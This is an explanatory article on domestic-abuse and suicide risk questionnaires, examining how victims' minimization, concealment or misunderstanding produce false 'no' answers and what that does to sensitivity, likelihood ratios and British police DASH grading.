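# Risk questionnaires that depend on the answers of frightened or constrained people

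## How does a risk questionnaire work, and what does a false "no" do to it?

A risk instrument is a fixed set of questions or indicators used to assign a level of risk. A police officer may complete one at the home of a woman whose partner has hit her, and the result helps decide how much protection she gets. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may kill themselves, and armies use them to screen soldiers returning from war. Much of the information comes from the respondent, whoever answers the questions. The respondent is usually a person, but it can be a language model when AI developers ask it about its own aims and conduct.

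People in danger sometimes answer no when the true answer is yes, and the questionnaire then gives a dangerous case a low score. Risk questionnaires also miss danger when everyone answers truthfully, because the harm may be rare, the questions poor, or the assessor in a hurry, or because nobody may check afterwards what happened to the person. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how a false "no" affects the calculation.

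### From answers to a level of risk

Many of these questionnaires assess domestic abuse. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, trace the early ones to North America in the 1990s, where clinics and probation services used them before the police did. Most British police forces now use a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence), which has 27 questions for the victim. Spain's police have had a national system, VioGén, since 2007.

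*The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how one Welsh police force uses the questionnaire. An officer asks the victim the questions, enters the answers on a mobile terminal and picks a rating of standard, medium or high. A supervisor confirms or changes that rating before the end of the shift. A wrong "no" can therefore come from the officer as well as the victim. The paper mentions earlier fieldwork in which researchers found an officer pasting in answers from a previous assessment, which can put a "no" on the form that the victim never gave.

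Some instruments are actuarial, which means that the developers decide beforehand how much each item counts, the assessor adds up the items that are present, and a table converts the total into a level of risk. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), one of three instruments that Pham, Nunes and colleagues (2025) compare in *The Factor Structure of Intimate Partner Violence Risk*, has 13 items worth one point each. Assessors can score it from police and court records, with or without interviewing the victim. A previous assault in the man's police file adds a point whatever the victim says, but her concern about future assaults adds a point only if she has told someone about it.

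With other instruments, the assessor works through a checklist and then judges the overall risk without a formula. This is called structured professional judgement. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA), for example, has 20 items. The assessor marks each one absent, partly present or present, then weighs them to reach a rating of low, moderate or high. One item is the man's extreme minimization or denial of his past assaults, so an abuser who plays down his record can raise his rating.

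DASH mixes the two approaches. Under SafeLives' *Dash risk checklist* (2015), the version for agencies other than the police, a case with 14 or more "yes" ticks normally goes to a meeting where several agencies plan the victim's protection. A professional with serious concerns can refer a case with fewer ticks. The guidance lists extreme fear and language barriers among the reasons a victim may have been unable to speak.

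A false "no" lowers an actuarial total by a point, and nothing in the calculation corrects it. An assessor using judgement can discount the answer, but only if something seems wrong, and much of the evidence that might reveal a problem comes from the same conversation. *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of the field, that actuarial scoring and judgement predict violence about equally well. The freedom to override answers therefore does not seem to have improved accuracy much on average, though it may matter a great deal in a particular case.

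### The terms for hits and misses

Risk assessment has borrowed its terms for judging a test from medicine. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the instrument flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. A false negative is a case rated low-risk in which the harm then occurs. The base rate is how common the harm is among everyone assessed.

Judging a test takes two measures because the share of correct results is misleading on its own. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on diagnostic tests, gives an invented example of 100 patients, five of whom are ill. A test that calls everybody healthy is right 95% of the time but finds none of the ill patients. A test that finds four of the five but also gives five false alarms is right only 94% of the time, so it scores lower on accuracy even though it is the useful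 one.

If an instrument produces a score, someone must also choose a cut-off, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The York page illustrates this with a blood enzyme that rises after a heart attack. With the cut-off at 80, doctors catch every heart attack in the sample but correctly clear only 42% of the other patients. At 200, they catch 93% and clear 91%.

To evaluate a score independently of any chosen cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a tool ranks a random harmed case above a random unharmed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pham and colleagues cite values between 0.65 and 0.74 for ODARA and an average of 0.63 for SARA's total score. Caulfield and colleagues point out that the base rate does not affect the AUC. This makes the AUC useful for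 comparing tools across settings, but it also means that a respectable AUC does not show how many alarms will be false when the harm is rare.

### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers have studied how answers go wrong for decades. In the usual model, which dates from the 1980s and appears in *Background Papers* (Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues), a respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, judge what they amount to and report an answer. Errors can occur at every step. For example, people asked about doctor visits in the past two weeks may mistake which two weeks are meant, merge two similar visits in memory, misjudge how long ago a visit was, or leave one out because it embarrasses them.

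The same steps apply to a harder question, such as whether a partner has ever tried to strangle or choke the respondent. Suppose he has twice pressed his forearm against her throat.

She may say no because she thinks strangling means two hands and a loss of consciousness. This is misunderstanding, in which the respondent answers a different question from the one asked because of wording, language, shock or a label she does not apply to her experience. It happens mostly at the first step, though the label can also cause an error later, when she judges whether the incident counts.

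She may instead understand the question and remember both evenings, but have come to think of them as scuffles that got out of hand. This is minimization, which means describing harm or danger as smaller than it is, often without meaning to deceive. It happens mainly at the judging step. Memory can contribute, since people find it hard to keep similar, repeated events apart. A respondent who has merged five incidents into one will sincerely describe a milder history than she has had.

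A woman may also understand the officer's question and know what happened, but say no because she expects to lose her children if she says yes. This is concealment, which means knowingly withholding or denying something because of the possible consequences of disclosing it. It happens at the reporting step, although Tourangeau and colleagues note that some people decide to refuse before they have searched their memory.

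The questionnaire records the same "no" for all three women. A clearer question might help the first woman but would not help the third.

People do not always follow the model's steps in order, and some pick an answer before the interviewer finishes speaking. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that this approach neglected motives and social pressure, which matter most when the respondent is afraid. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, conclude from the survey evidence that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the person has anything awkward to report. This is a problem for a risk questionnaire because it exists to find the people with the most to report.

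### What withheld answers do to a "yes" and a "no"

Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them in serious danger, all answer a single yes-or-no question honestly. Of the 100 in danger, 80 say yes, as do 90 of the other 900, so the question has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The 20 people in danger who say no are telling the truth; perhaps the question is about weapons and their partners have never used one. Of the 830 people who say no, 20 (2.4%) are in danger, compared with 10% of the whole group, so a "no" indicates a lower risk.

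If 40% of those 80 people say no instead, and everyone else's answers stay the same, only 48 people in danger still say yes, and sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The group saying no grows to 862 people, of whom 52 (6.0%) are in danger.

A likelihood ratio expresses the change as one number for each answer. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines it as the probability of a given result among people who have the condition, divided by its probability among people who do not. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds of danger start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. After the withholding, a "yes" has a ratio of 0.48 / 0.10 = 4.8, which moves the odds to 4.8 to 9, a probability of about 35%. A "no" has a ratio of 0.52 / 0.90 = 0.58, which divides the odds by about 1.7.

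| Share of the 80 who withhold their "yes" | Sensitivity | In danger among those who say yes | In danger among those who say no | A "yes" multiplies the odds by | A "no" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 47% | 2.4% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 42% | 4.3% | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 35% | 6.0% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 26% | 7.7% | 3.2 | 1.3 |

A "no" is reassuring only if people in danger rarely say it, so it stops being reassuring when fear leads many of them to. A "yes" loses some force too, but it remains informative because safe people still rarely say it. This assumes that safe people have no reason to claim danger. If a "yes" can get them a flat or a discharge from the army, some will say it falsely, and it will become even less informative.

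A "no" can be weak evidence even when everyone answers truthfully. Deeks and Altman give the example of heavy smoking as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Only 28% of patients with the disease had smoked that heavily (the sensitivity), while almost 99% of those without it had not (the specificity). A heavy smoking history raises a 10% chance of disease to 69%. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.73, which lowers the 10% only to about 7.5%. An analyst who saw only the likelihood ratios could not tell whether patients were concealing something or the question was a poor one. Likewise, in the worked example, 32 of the 52 false negatives come from withheld answers and 20 from the question itself, but an agency looking at its files would see only the total.

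When danger is rare, the harm done by false "no" answers is harder to see. If the same 100 people in danger were among 10,000 people instead of 1,000, with the same question and the same withholding, the question would still miss 52 of them. But only about 0.6% of those who said "no" would be in danger, which looks safe. Rarity also makes a "yes" less predictive. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) found that only 0.3% of people outside psychiatric care who had expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, though such thoughts did raise the odds.

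### A "no" against the record

One DASH question asks whether the abuser has a criminal history or has been in trouble with the police. The answer can be checked against police records, which is a form of corroboration, meaning evidence about the same fact from a source other than the respondent. Turner and colleagues compared the forms from a large British force with its records of criminal charges. The records agreed with 92.0% of "yes" answers but contradicted 52.1% of "no" answers. The second figure understates the share of "no" answers that were false, because the records covered only the force's own area.

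We can do the same arithmetic with those percentages as with the invented ones. Given how often each answer appeared on the forms, roughly 68% of the abusers had a record. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of a record by a little over 5, and a "no" divides them by about 2, which is close to the example with 40% withholding. The false "no" answers probably have a different cause, though. A woman may not know about her partner's conviction, rather than be minimizing or concealing it, and the officers had not corrected her answer from their own files.

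"Not known" should be treated differently from "no". When the form had "not known" for this question, the abuser had a record 75.8% of the time, more often than the average. SafeLives tells its practitioners to tick "don't know" wherever a "no" would give a misleadingly low level of risk, and some evidence supports this. Laake and colleagues studied 517 young people entering psychiatric units and care homes in Norway, where staff filled in a 12-item violence checklist on arrival. On 11 of the 12 items, violence during the stay was more common after a "don't know" than after a "no". Most of the differences were small, and only the difference for lack of empathy remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for sex and type of institution. This is modest evidence against the habit of scoring a blank as zero.

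Measured sensitivity can also make an instrument look better than it is, because researchers can count a false negative only if they learn that the harm occurred. Turner and colleagues could count only later violence that reached the police, and they suspect that victims living under a partner's control are less likely to call. If fear leads a woman to deny the danger and later keeps her from reporting an assault, her "low" rating is counted as correct.

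### Many questions and one cut-off

A long questionnaire might seem to protect against the odd false "no", since one answer in 27 should not matter much. It depends on how close the person is to the line. Suppose the cut-off is 14 and a victim's true answers include 16 that are "yes", so an honest form would flag her with two to spare. Let her withhold each of the 16 with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. On average she gives 12.8 of them. She reaches 14 only if she withholds two or fewer, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

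P(at least 14) = 120 × 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2² + 16 × 0.8¹⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.35

Because she tends to hold back one "yes" answer in five, she is more likely to miss the threshold than to reach it. With the same tendency, someone with 20 true "yes" answers would reach it 91% of the time, and someone with exactly 14 would reach it 4% of the time.

If the cut-off were lowered to 12, the woman with 16 true answers would reach it about 80% of the time. But every safe person who honestly scores 12 or 13 would also be flagged, and Caulfield and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms spread limited help more thinly and could even lead to more violence. A lower cut-off would correct the problem if every victim held back exactly two answers, because the order of the scores would not change. Real respondents hold back different numbers of answers, so the scores of people in danger mix with those of people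 who are safe, and no cut-off can separate the two groups. This mixing lowers the AUC. For the single question above, counting ties as half, it falls from 0.85 with honest answers to 0.69 when 40% of the true "yes" answers are missing.

Independence was assumed only for convenience, and in practice people withhold answers in clusters. A woman who decides not to talk about sexual violence, strangling or threats to kill withholds three answers at once, and her total falls from 16 to 13. Another woman sends the officer away and withholds them all. The blanks in Turner and colleagues' data are also clustered. All 27 answers were "not known" on 19% of the forms, while only 11% had a mix of blanks and answers. If answers went missing independently, a form would almost never be entirely blank. Officers may never have asked the questions on some of the blank forms, so the 19% doesn't measure how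 many people were afraid to answer.

If the withheld answers are clustered in some victims, the questionnaire misses different people. Suppose that among victims with 16 true "yes" answers, one in five says nothing and the rest answer in full. The share of answers withheld is still 20%, but 80% of these victims now reach the cut-off instead of 35%. The remaining fifth score zero, and any cut-off low enough to catch them would flag everyone. If the officer has written "not known" 27 times, a supervisor can at least see that the assessment did not take place, whereas a form with 27 "no" answers looks like that of a person who is perfectly safe.

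## Why do people in danger understate it?

A woman who answers "no" to every question may believe her answers, or she may have decided beforehand to disclose nothing. To find out which, researchers have questioned people later, when honesty is less risky. When the woman had died, they questioned someone who knew her.

### Minimization

Much of the evidence on whether women foresee lethal violence comes from a study in 12 American cities. Of 456 women whom a current or former partner had killed or nearly killed, only about half had perceived the risk accurately, according to *Helping Women Understand Their Risk in Situations of Intimate Partner Violence* (2004).

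Campbell, Koziol-McLain and colleagues had to rely on other people's memories to reconstruct how the women who died had perceived their danger (*Research Results From a National Study of Intimate Partner Homicide*, 2004). They began with 545 killings and used police or medical examiners' records to identify at least two people per victim who might know about the relationship. They found a knowledgeable person, whom they call a proxy, in 373 cases, and 307 proxies agreed to an interview of 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers then dropped 87 cases because of the victim's age or because the proxy knew of no earlier abuse, which left 220. For comparison, they telephoned women in the same cities at random and found 356 whose partners had assaulted, seriously threatened or stalked them in the past two years.

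According to the proxies who answered for them, 49% of the dead women had not thought the man would kill them. This figure is rough. The proxies knew the women had been killed, so they may have remembered warnings that nobody noticed at the time. Some women may also have hidden their fear from their proxies, in which case the researchers counted them as not having seen the danger. The researchers also left out victims whose proxies knew of no abuse, so the women who had hidden the most are missing.

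The same interviews offer better evidence of minimization. According to the proxies, 74% of the murdered women had heard the man threaten to kill them, but only about half had believed him capable of it. So at least about a quarter of the victims had heard a threat and still not thought him capable of killing them. If the proxies were right about both things, these women knew about the threats but underestimated the danger.

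Questions about events also did better than the woman's own judgment of the danger. Campbell's Danger Assessment is a short yes-or-no checklist covering things such as weapons, choking and threats. A threshold of six "yes" answers identifies 69% of the murdered women and 20% of the comparison group. The woman's belief that her partner could kill her identifies about 50% and 25%, so it misses more of the murdered women and flags more of the comparison group. All these figures may make the questions look more accurate than they are, because people who knew about the murder answered for the murdered women, while the women in the comparison group answered for themselves and may have played things down.

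A woman who minimizes the violence is already saying what she thinks, so promising her confidentiality would do little. To correct for minimization, assessors have to record what happened separately from her opinion of it. The Danger Assessment includes a calendar exercise meant to help a woman recall how much violence there has been, but Campbell and colleagues did not test whether it works.

Christina Nicolaidis of Oregon Health and Science University led a study of 30 women who had survived a partner's attempt to kill them. The Badger Herald (2003) reported that 14 of them had not known their lives were at risk and said the attack had "completely surprised" them. In the interviews, the women often talked more about money, drink, drugs or infidelity than about the danger to themselves.

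Minimization does not explain all of this surprise. Nearly all the women had experienced earlier violence or control, but it had not always been severe, and some had few of the usual warning signs. Most of the attempts happened when the relationship was changing or ending. A woman with a mild history could have answered every question truthfully a month before the attempt and still received a low score. Her score would be a false negative caused by weak indicators and a rare outcome.

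### Concealment

*When the clinician becomes the manager* (Strobel, 2026) cites a survey of psychotherapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts. Fear of practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization, was a reason for 70% of them, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. People's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence, and the survey missed anyone unwilling to admit the concealment to a researcher. Even so, it suggests that many of these clients would stay silent if the threat were reduced. Shame is another known motive, and a promise not to hospitalize anyone would not remove it.

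*I just held it to myself* (Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after a birth. Most had feared that staff would judge them unfit mothers. One told her doctor she was doing great because she did not want to be separated from her child, and the conversation ended there. Another reported all her symptoms of depression on a form but answered "no" about harming herself, because she thought the clinic asked that question in order to take babies away. She told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts, but not that she was close to acting on them. If she had been equally open on a questionnaire that asks only whether such thoughts exist, her "yes" would have been correct but would not have shown how serious her situation was.

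One woman played down her self-harm because she expected staff to commit her to hospital before trying therapy or medication. She had no plan to kill herself and saw this as preventing a false alarm. It is hard to know whether she judged her risk correctly, but a respondent who thinks the assessor will overreact has a reason to understate her risk even when she wants help.

Fear was only part of the problem. Some participants had never been asked specifically about suicide, and several thought the doctor was asking only because the job required it. One volunteered that she was depressed and found that the staff did not know what to do next. Less fear among patients would not have fixed these failures in screening and follow-up.

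Victims of domestic abuse often fear what their partner will do if they disclose it. Thorburn and Arathoon (2023), in *What Risk Data from 500 Clients Tells Us*, analysed risk assessments from women's refuges in New Zealand. For 56% of the women, the violence had previously worsened when they took steps towards separation or safety. Among the mothers, 49% had partners who had taken the children or threatened to. In 42% of cases the man had breached a protection order or bail conditions, and many women whose orders he had breached said that no charge followed. A woman who expects retaliation is therefore often reasoning from experience, although the figures cover only women who came to a refuge and do not show how many others stayed silent. Fear of deportation, which the figures do not cover, could give a woman whose visa depends on her partner a similar reason to keep quiet.

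If a woman doesn't report a man's violence, his next partner can also be left without evidence of it. Eriksson, Mazerolle and McPhedran (2022), in *Giving voice to the silenced victims*, interviewed eight relatives and friends of Australian women killed by partners or former partners. One interviewee said that the man had been violent in earlier relationships, but that none of those women had told the police because they feared more violence. An officer checking his record to corroborate a later partner's account would have found no complaints from them.

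A mother may understate a man's violence because she fears a child abuse report as well as the man himself. The Danger Assessment asks whether he is violent towards the children, and a "yes" could have obliged Campbell's interviewers to make such a report. They asked instead whether anyone had ever reported him for child abuse, and they suggest that practitioners do the same unless the woman clearly understands the consequences of a "yes" to the original question. The replacement misses men whose violence towards their children was never reported, but a mother can answer it without triggering a new report.

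Any attempt to reduce concealment has to change the consequences of an answer or who learns of it. Interviewing a woman alone may help if she fears her partner, but it will not help if she fears the interviewer. A promise of confidentiality works only if the assessor can keep it, which is difficult where the law requires a report.

Strobel adds that a patient who hides suicidal intent may keep attending appointments and complete a safety plan. Strobel wants researchers to test this hypothesis. If it is right, a patient's cooperation is weak evidence that they are answering honestly.

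### Misunderstanding

Some people would describe the danger if the question used different words. One of the women Kobylski and colleagues interviewed said she would have answered "no" to a question about suicidal thoughts, because that was not how she understood her state of mind. She would have recognized it in a question about ending things or escaping. She also connected her reaction to the shame attached to suicide when she was growing up, so vocabulary was only part of the problem. This problem was less common in the group than fear of the consequences.

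The word "abuse" can cause the same trouble. Six of the eight Australian informants knew of earlier physical violence by the man who later killed the woman, but the women had often not thought of it as violence or abuse. A friend of one victim said, "I don't think he was violent enough for her to call it abuse." All eight informants described controlling behaviour, such as monitoring a woman's movements or cutting her off from friends, but few of the victims had connected it with domestic violence. A woman who thinks domestic violence means frequent black eyes can honestly answer "no" when asked about it, even if her partner constantly monitors where she is.

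The study had eight volunteers, so it can illustrate the problem but not measure it. The informants had often shared the women's idea of what counts as abuse, which makes it hard to separate the victims' views from their families' views. Two of the women had gone to the police. One of them recognized the danger and asked for a restraining order about a week before her death, but her cousin said she did not get it because there was too little evidence of violence.

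A much larger South African study, *Attempted Femicide*, shows how much a count can depend on the question. Of 3,742 women, 30.2% said that a partner had ever tried to kill them. Another 80 described a life-threatening situation he had created, such as cutting the brakes on a car, which raised the total to 32.4%. But 38.5% of the women had experienced strangulation. Even if this group included every woman who reported an attempt on her life, about 230 others had experienced strangulation without reporting an attempt. Some may have been right that he did not mean to kill them, but questions only about attempted killing would still have missed a dangerous act.

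Asking about specific acts instead of naming the category would address this kind of error. It can also help an assessor work out why someone answered "no". A woman who says she has not been abused, but then says that someone has put a hand around her throat, has probably misunderstood the label. If she tells a police officer that this did not happen but tells a researcher a month later that it did, she more likely concealed it from the officer, though she may also have come to see the event differently.

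### When victims predict correctly

Several studies have found that victims' opinions still help to predict further violence. The University of Michigan press release *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse* describes research by Arlene Weisz, Richard Tolman and Daniel Saunders on 177 women who had suffered severe abuse. Four months later, nearly all the women who had predicted no further violence proved correct, as did a majority of those who had strongly predicted more. The success of the "no" predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of them would come true anyway if severe violence were uncommon over four months. But the women's predictions also improved on established risk factors, which is stronger evidence that their opinions are useful.

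Heckert and Gondolf (2004), in *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, followed men on four American programmes for domestic abusers, interviewing them and their partners every three months for 15 months. In the main analysis of 499 cases, 23% of the men assaulted a partner repeatedly. A statistical model using the men's and women's characteristics and reports identified 58% of these repeat offenders. Adding the women's perceptions of risk raised this to 70% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 19% to 16%. The researchers chose variables partly because they classified these same men well, so the model would probably do worse on new cases.

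They also compared the women's perceptions, on their own, with three risk instruments that they reconstructed from the interview data.

| What the prediction used | Repeat offenders identified | Other men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kingston screening instrument | 11% | 5% |
| SARA, total score | 43% | 27% |
| Danger Assessment, from the woman's reports | 66% | 33% |
| How likely she thought violence was | 52% | 26% |
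| How safe she felt | 63% | 40% |
| Danger Assessment plus how likely she thought violence was | 63% | 27% |

The woman's estimate of how likely violence was did better than SARA on both measures. Adding it to the Danger Assessment removed some false alarms but identified slightly fewer offenders. Gondolf and Heckert (2003), in *Determinants of Women's Perceptions of Risk in Battering Relationships*, suggest that women notice subtler and more varied cues than a checklist contains, and that they revise their judgement as things change.

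In the *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study*, Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005) found that four structured methods were more accurate than victims' own predictions, though far from perfect. A Canadian government review, *The Validity of Risk Assessments for Intimate Partner Violence* (2007), still described it as unknown whether the scales were more accurate than asking a woman if she expected another assault. Holdford, Moore and Connor-Smith (2011) summarized the research and reported that the evidence favoured using both scales and women's predictions, which together predicted repeat violence better than either alone.

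### Why both findings can be true

The most detailed figures on victims' mistakes come from Bennett Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues (2007), in *Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing their Risk of Re-abuse*. They asked women seeking help from a shelter or a court to rate the risk from their partners over the next year, then asked 18 months later what had happened. Of the 246 women in the analysis, 66% had been right. That is better than chance, but predicting no further abuse for every woman would have been right 74% of the time.

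Sixty-four of the women were abused again, and only 28 of them (44%) had rated their risk as high. Of the 182 who were not, 134 (74%) had rated their risk as low. In the homicide study, about 50% of the murdered women had believed the man capable of killing, and about 75% of the comparison group had not. The two studies used different questions and measured different harms, but their results are close. A woman's fear is informative, but relying on it misses about half of the women who come to harm. Researchers who begin with murdered women notice that half were not afraid, while those who follow a whole group notice that the women's predictions are better than chance.

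*Helping Women Understand Their Risk in Situations of Intimate Partner Violence* also describes women as unlikely to overestimate the danger. A sample of women whose partners killed or nearly killed them cannot establish that, because none of them could have overestimated it. Bennett Cattaneo and colleagues followed women regardless of what later happened to them, and found that 48 had overestimated their risk and 36 had underestimated it. After accounting for how common further abuse was, they found no general bias in either direction.

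Some of those 36 errors may come from a mistake in data collection. The first interview covered the risk of injury and of an attempt to kill, but not the risk of assault, which the follow-up counted too. A woman who correctly expected to be hit but not injured would have given a low rating and been counted as a false negative. Other errors look more like minimization. Women who drank more or used more drugs were more likely to rate their risk too low, perhaps because they used these substances to avoid thinking about the danger. Among women who gave low ratings, those with a history of more severe violence were also more often wrong, though the evidence for this was weaker.

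The studies also reached different women. Those in Bennett Cattaneo's sample had already gone to a shelter or a court, and most of the men in Heckert and Gondolf's sample had not joined their programme voluntarily. By contrast, few of the women in the 12-city study had seen a domestic violence advocate in the year before the attack, while far more had seen a doctor or nurse. Women who have sought help for abuse have at least recognized that something is wrong, so their predictions probably make victims in general look more perceptive than they are.

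A person who correctly predicts violence can also prevent it by acting on the prediction. In most of Heckert and Gondolf's comparisons, men whose partners felt "somewhat safe" were more likely to assault repeatedly than men whose partners felt "very safe". Men whose partners felt unsafe or did not know were not clearly more or less likely to do so than the "very safe" group. Heckert and Gondolf suggest, but did not test, that women who felt in danger had left or taken precautions, while those who were only uneasy had not. If they are right, some women whose fears looked like false alarms had judged the danger correctly and acted on it.

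In all of these studies, the women gave their predictions to researchers, who were not deciding whether to arrest the man or remove the children. The results therefore reflect what women believe more than what they would tell a police officer. Asking a victim for her prediction can add knowledge that a checklist lacks, but if she is afraid of the consequences, she can withhold her prediction as easily as she can withhold facts.

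## How well does the British police questionnaire find victims in danger?

British police have asked victims the DASH questions since 2009. Researchers can compare the completed forms with police records of which victims were later seriously harmed, though these records include only harm the police heard about.

The 27 questions cover the victim's injuries and fears, separation, pregnancy, stalking, strangulation, sexual abuse, and the abuser's criminal history and suicide threats. The officer records each answer as "yes", "no" or "not known" and then grades the case, using the threshold of 14 "yes" answers as a guide.

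*Police Attempts to Predict Domestic Murder and Serious Assaults* (Thornton, 2017) sets out the three risk grades. "Standard" means the evidence does not point to serious harm. "Medium" means the abuser could cause serious harm but probably won't unless something changes, for example if he loses his home or the relationship ends. "High" means he could cause serious harm at any time.

Victims graded "high" get far more help than those given the other two grades. The police refer them to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC), and under SafeLives' *DASH resources* they should also get an independent domestic violence adviser. The College of Policing's *Risks and vulnerabilities*, the official guidance for officers, warns that some forces pass a case to specialists only if it reaches a certain grade. If the first officer wrongly chooses "standard", the case may never get a second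 look.

### What happened after the forms

Turner and colleagues started with about 350,000 domestic abuse incidents that one large urban force attended between 2011 and 2016. They kept only the first incident between each abuser and victim, and only if it followed at least two years without another and had a full year of records after it. This left about 86,000 incidents. They then removed forms with every question unanswered and analysed the 41,570 incidents of abuse by partners and ex-partners separately from other domestic abuse.

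A victim counted as seriously harmed if the records showed that, within 365 days, someone was charged with a violent or sexual offence against her at least as severe as assault with injury. This happened to 5.6% of the partner-abuse victims. Officers had graded only 5.7% of these seriously harmed victims as high-risk.

| Officer's grade | Share of all partner-abuse cases | Share of victims who were later seriously harmed | Chance of serious harm within a year |
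|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 67.2% | about 5% |
| Medium | 20.1% | 27.0% | about 8% |
| High | 3.7% | 5.7% | about 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. If officers had assigned their high grades at random, they would have caught 3.7% of the victims who later came to harm, so their judgement added two percentage points. A "standard" grade divides the odds of harm by only about 1.1. A "no" in the earlier worked example lowered the odds more, even when 60% of the true "yes" answers were missing.

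The officers' grades had an AUC of 0.544, barely better than guessing. To find out whether officers were misreading good information, Turner and colleagues gave the same answers to eight kinds of statistical model. The one they preferred, a logistic regression that weights each answer by how well it predicts harm, reached 0.596. More complex models did not do meaningfully better, so the answers themselves contained little information about who would be harmed. The researchers estimate that grading by the preferred model would identify about 40 more victims a year in that force, out of roughly 1,800 who come to serious harm.

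The preferred model kept 12 of the 27 questions. For a victim who answered "no" to everything, its estimate of the chance of serious harm was 3.6%, only about a third below the average of 5.6%.

The victim's fear and her saying that the abuse was getting worse influenced officers most. The model for partner abuse included neither question. This is hard to reconcile with the studies in which women's own predictions improved on the checklists. Women may hide their fear from the police more than from researchers, or they may act on it and avoid the harm. The police data can't distinguish between these explanations.

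Restricting the study to first incidents might have made the task harder, since officers know less about a couple they have not met before. Turner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen incident per couple. The AUC rose to 0.569 for officers and 0.613 for the model, both still poor.

### What a blank answer means

About 16,000 of the 86,000 forms (19%) were entirely blank. The researchers had already discarded incidents without a risk grade, so officers had graded every one of these cases without recording a single answer. The results above exclude these victims.

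Blanks were also common on the remaining forms. In the partner-abuse cases, 1% had no answer about injury, 6.3% had none about fear, and about 7% to 10% had none for each later question. The question about sexual abuse was left blank most often, in 9.8% of cases. An officer can often see an injury without asking, so this pattern would fit if some interviews stopped at the first question.

Turner and colleagues kept "not known" as a separate answer in their model. Its effect appears as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of later harm after a given answer with the odds after a "no", if the victim's other answers are the same. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal. The asterisks below mark ratios that are not clearly different from 1.

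| Question, in partner-abuse cases | "Yes" compared with "no" | "Not known" compared with "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has he been in trouble with the police? | 1.63 | 1.21 |
| Are you pregnant, or have you had a baby in the past 18 months? | 1.57 | 1.11* |
| Has he tried to strangle, choke, suffocate or drown you? | 1.28 | 0.89* |
| Does he constantly contact, follow or harass you? | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Does he do or say sexual things that hurt you or make you feel bad? | 0.91* | 1.68 |
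| Do you feel isolated from friends and family? | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| Has he threatened to hurt or kill the children? | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The most striking result is that an answer of "not known" to the sexual abuse question predicted later harm, although a "yes" did not. If a victim answered "no" to every other question, leaving this one blank raises the estimated risk from 3.6% to about 5.9%. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.36 to 2.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers used software to choose which questions to keep, which tends to make such intervals too narrow.

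The coefficient shows only that "not known" and "no" were not equivalent for this question in this force. Some women who were suffering sexual violence may have refused to discuss it. In other cases, the abuser or a child may have been within earshot, or the officer may have been too uncomfortable to ask. An officer who skips the hardest question may also do less to protect the victim afterwards, which would produce the same ratio even if no victim concealed anything. To learn why the answers differed, researchers would need officers to record whether the victim refused to answer, did not understand the question or was never asked it.

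It is just as hard to explain why a "yes" did not predict harm. If many women who had suffered sexual abuse answered "no", the "no" group would be at greater risk than its answers suggested, and would differ less from the "yes" group. But it would also differ less from the "not known" group, and that difference remained large. Perhaps the women who said "yes" were more likely to leave or to accept help. A similar explanation might account for the even stranger result that a "yes" about threats to the children went with much lower odds of later harm.

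An answer of "not known" did not always indicate more danger than "no". For the questions about isolation and threats to the children, it was associated with less harm. In cases that did not involve partners, the ratios for "not known" ranged from 0.09 to 3.5 across the questions. Only about 290 victims in that group came to serious harm, so a few cases could change a ratio substantially.

Because blanks usually occur together, combining the ratios makes more sense than picking one. Suppose a victim says that she has no injury and the officer records nothing else. Multiplying the model's other 11 ratios for "not known" gives 1.89, which raises her estimated risk from 3.6% to about 6.6%. This figure is rough because each ratio is uncertain, but it is slightly above the average and well above the figure for a woman who denies everything. It agrees with the Norwegian study of "don't know" answers.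 An officer with a blank form knows too little about the victim to treat her as safer than average.

### Why the forms miss so many victims

Turner and colleagues think the way officers collect the answers is probably part of the problem. Officers often ask the questions in a rushed and stressful encounter, and some do not understand controlling behaviour or realize that victims play it down. In a preliminary analysis, the officers who graded cases most accurately had recorded answers that predicted harm better. These officers may have been better at getting people to talk, but they may also have been sent to different kinds of case, so the finding needs a proper test.

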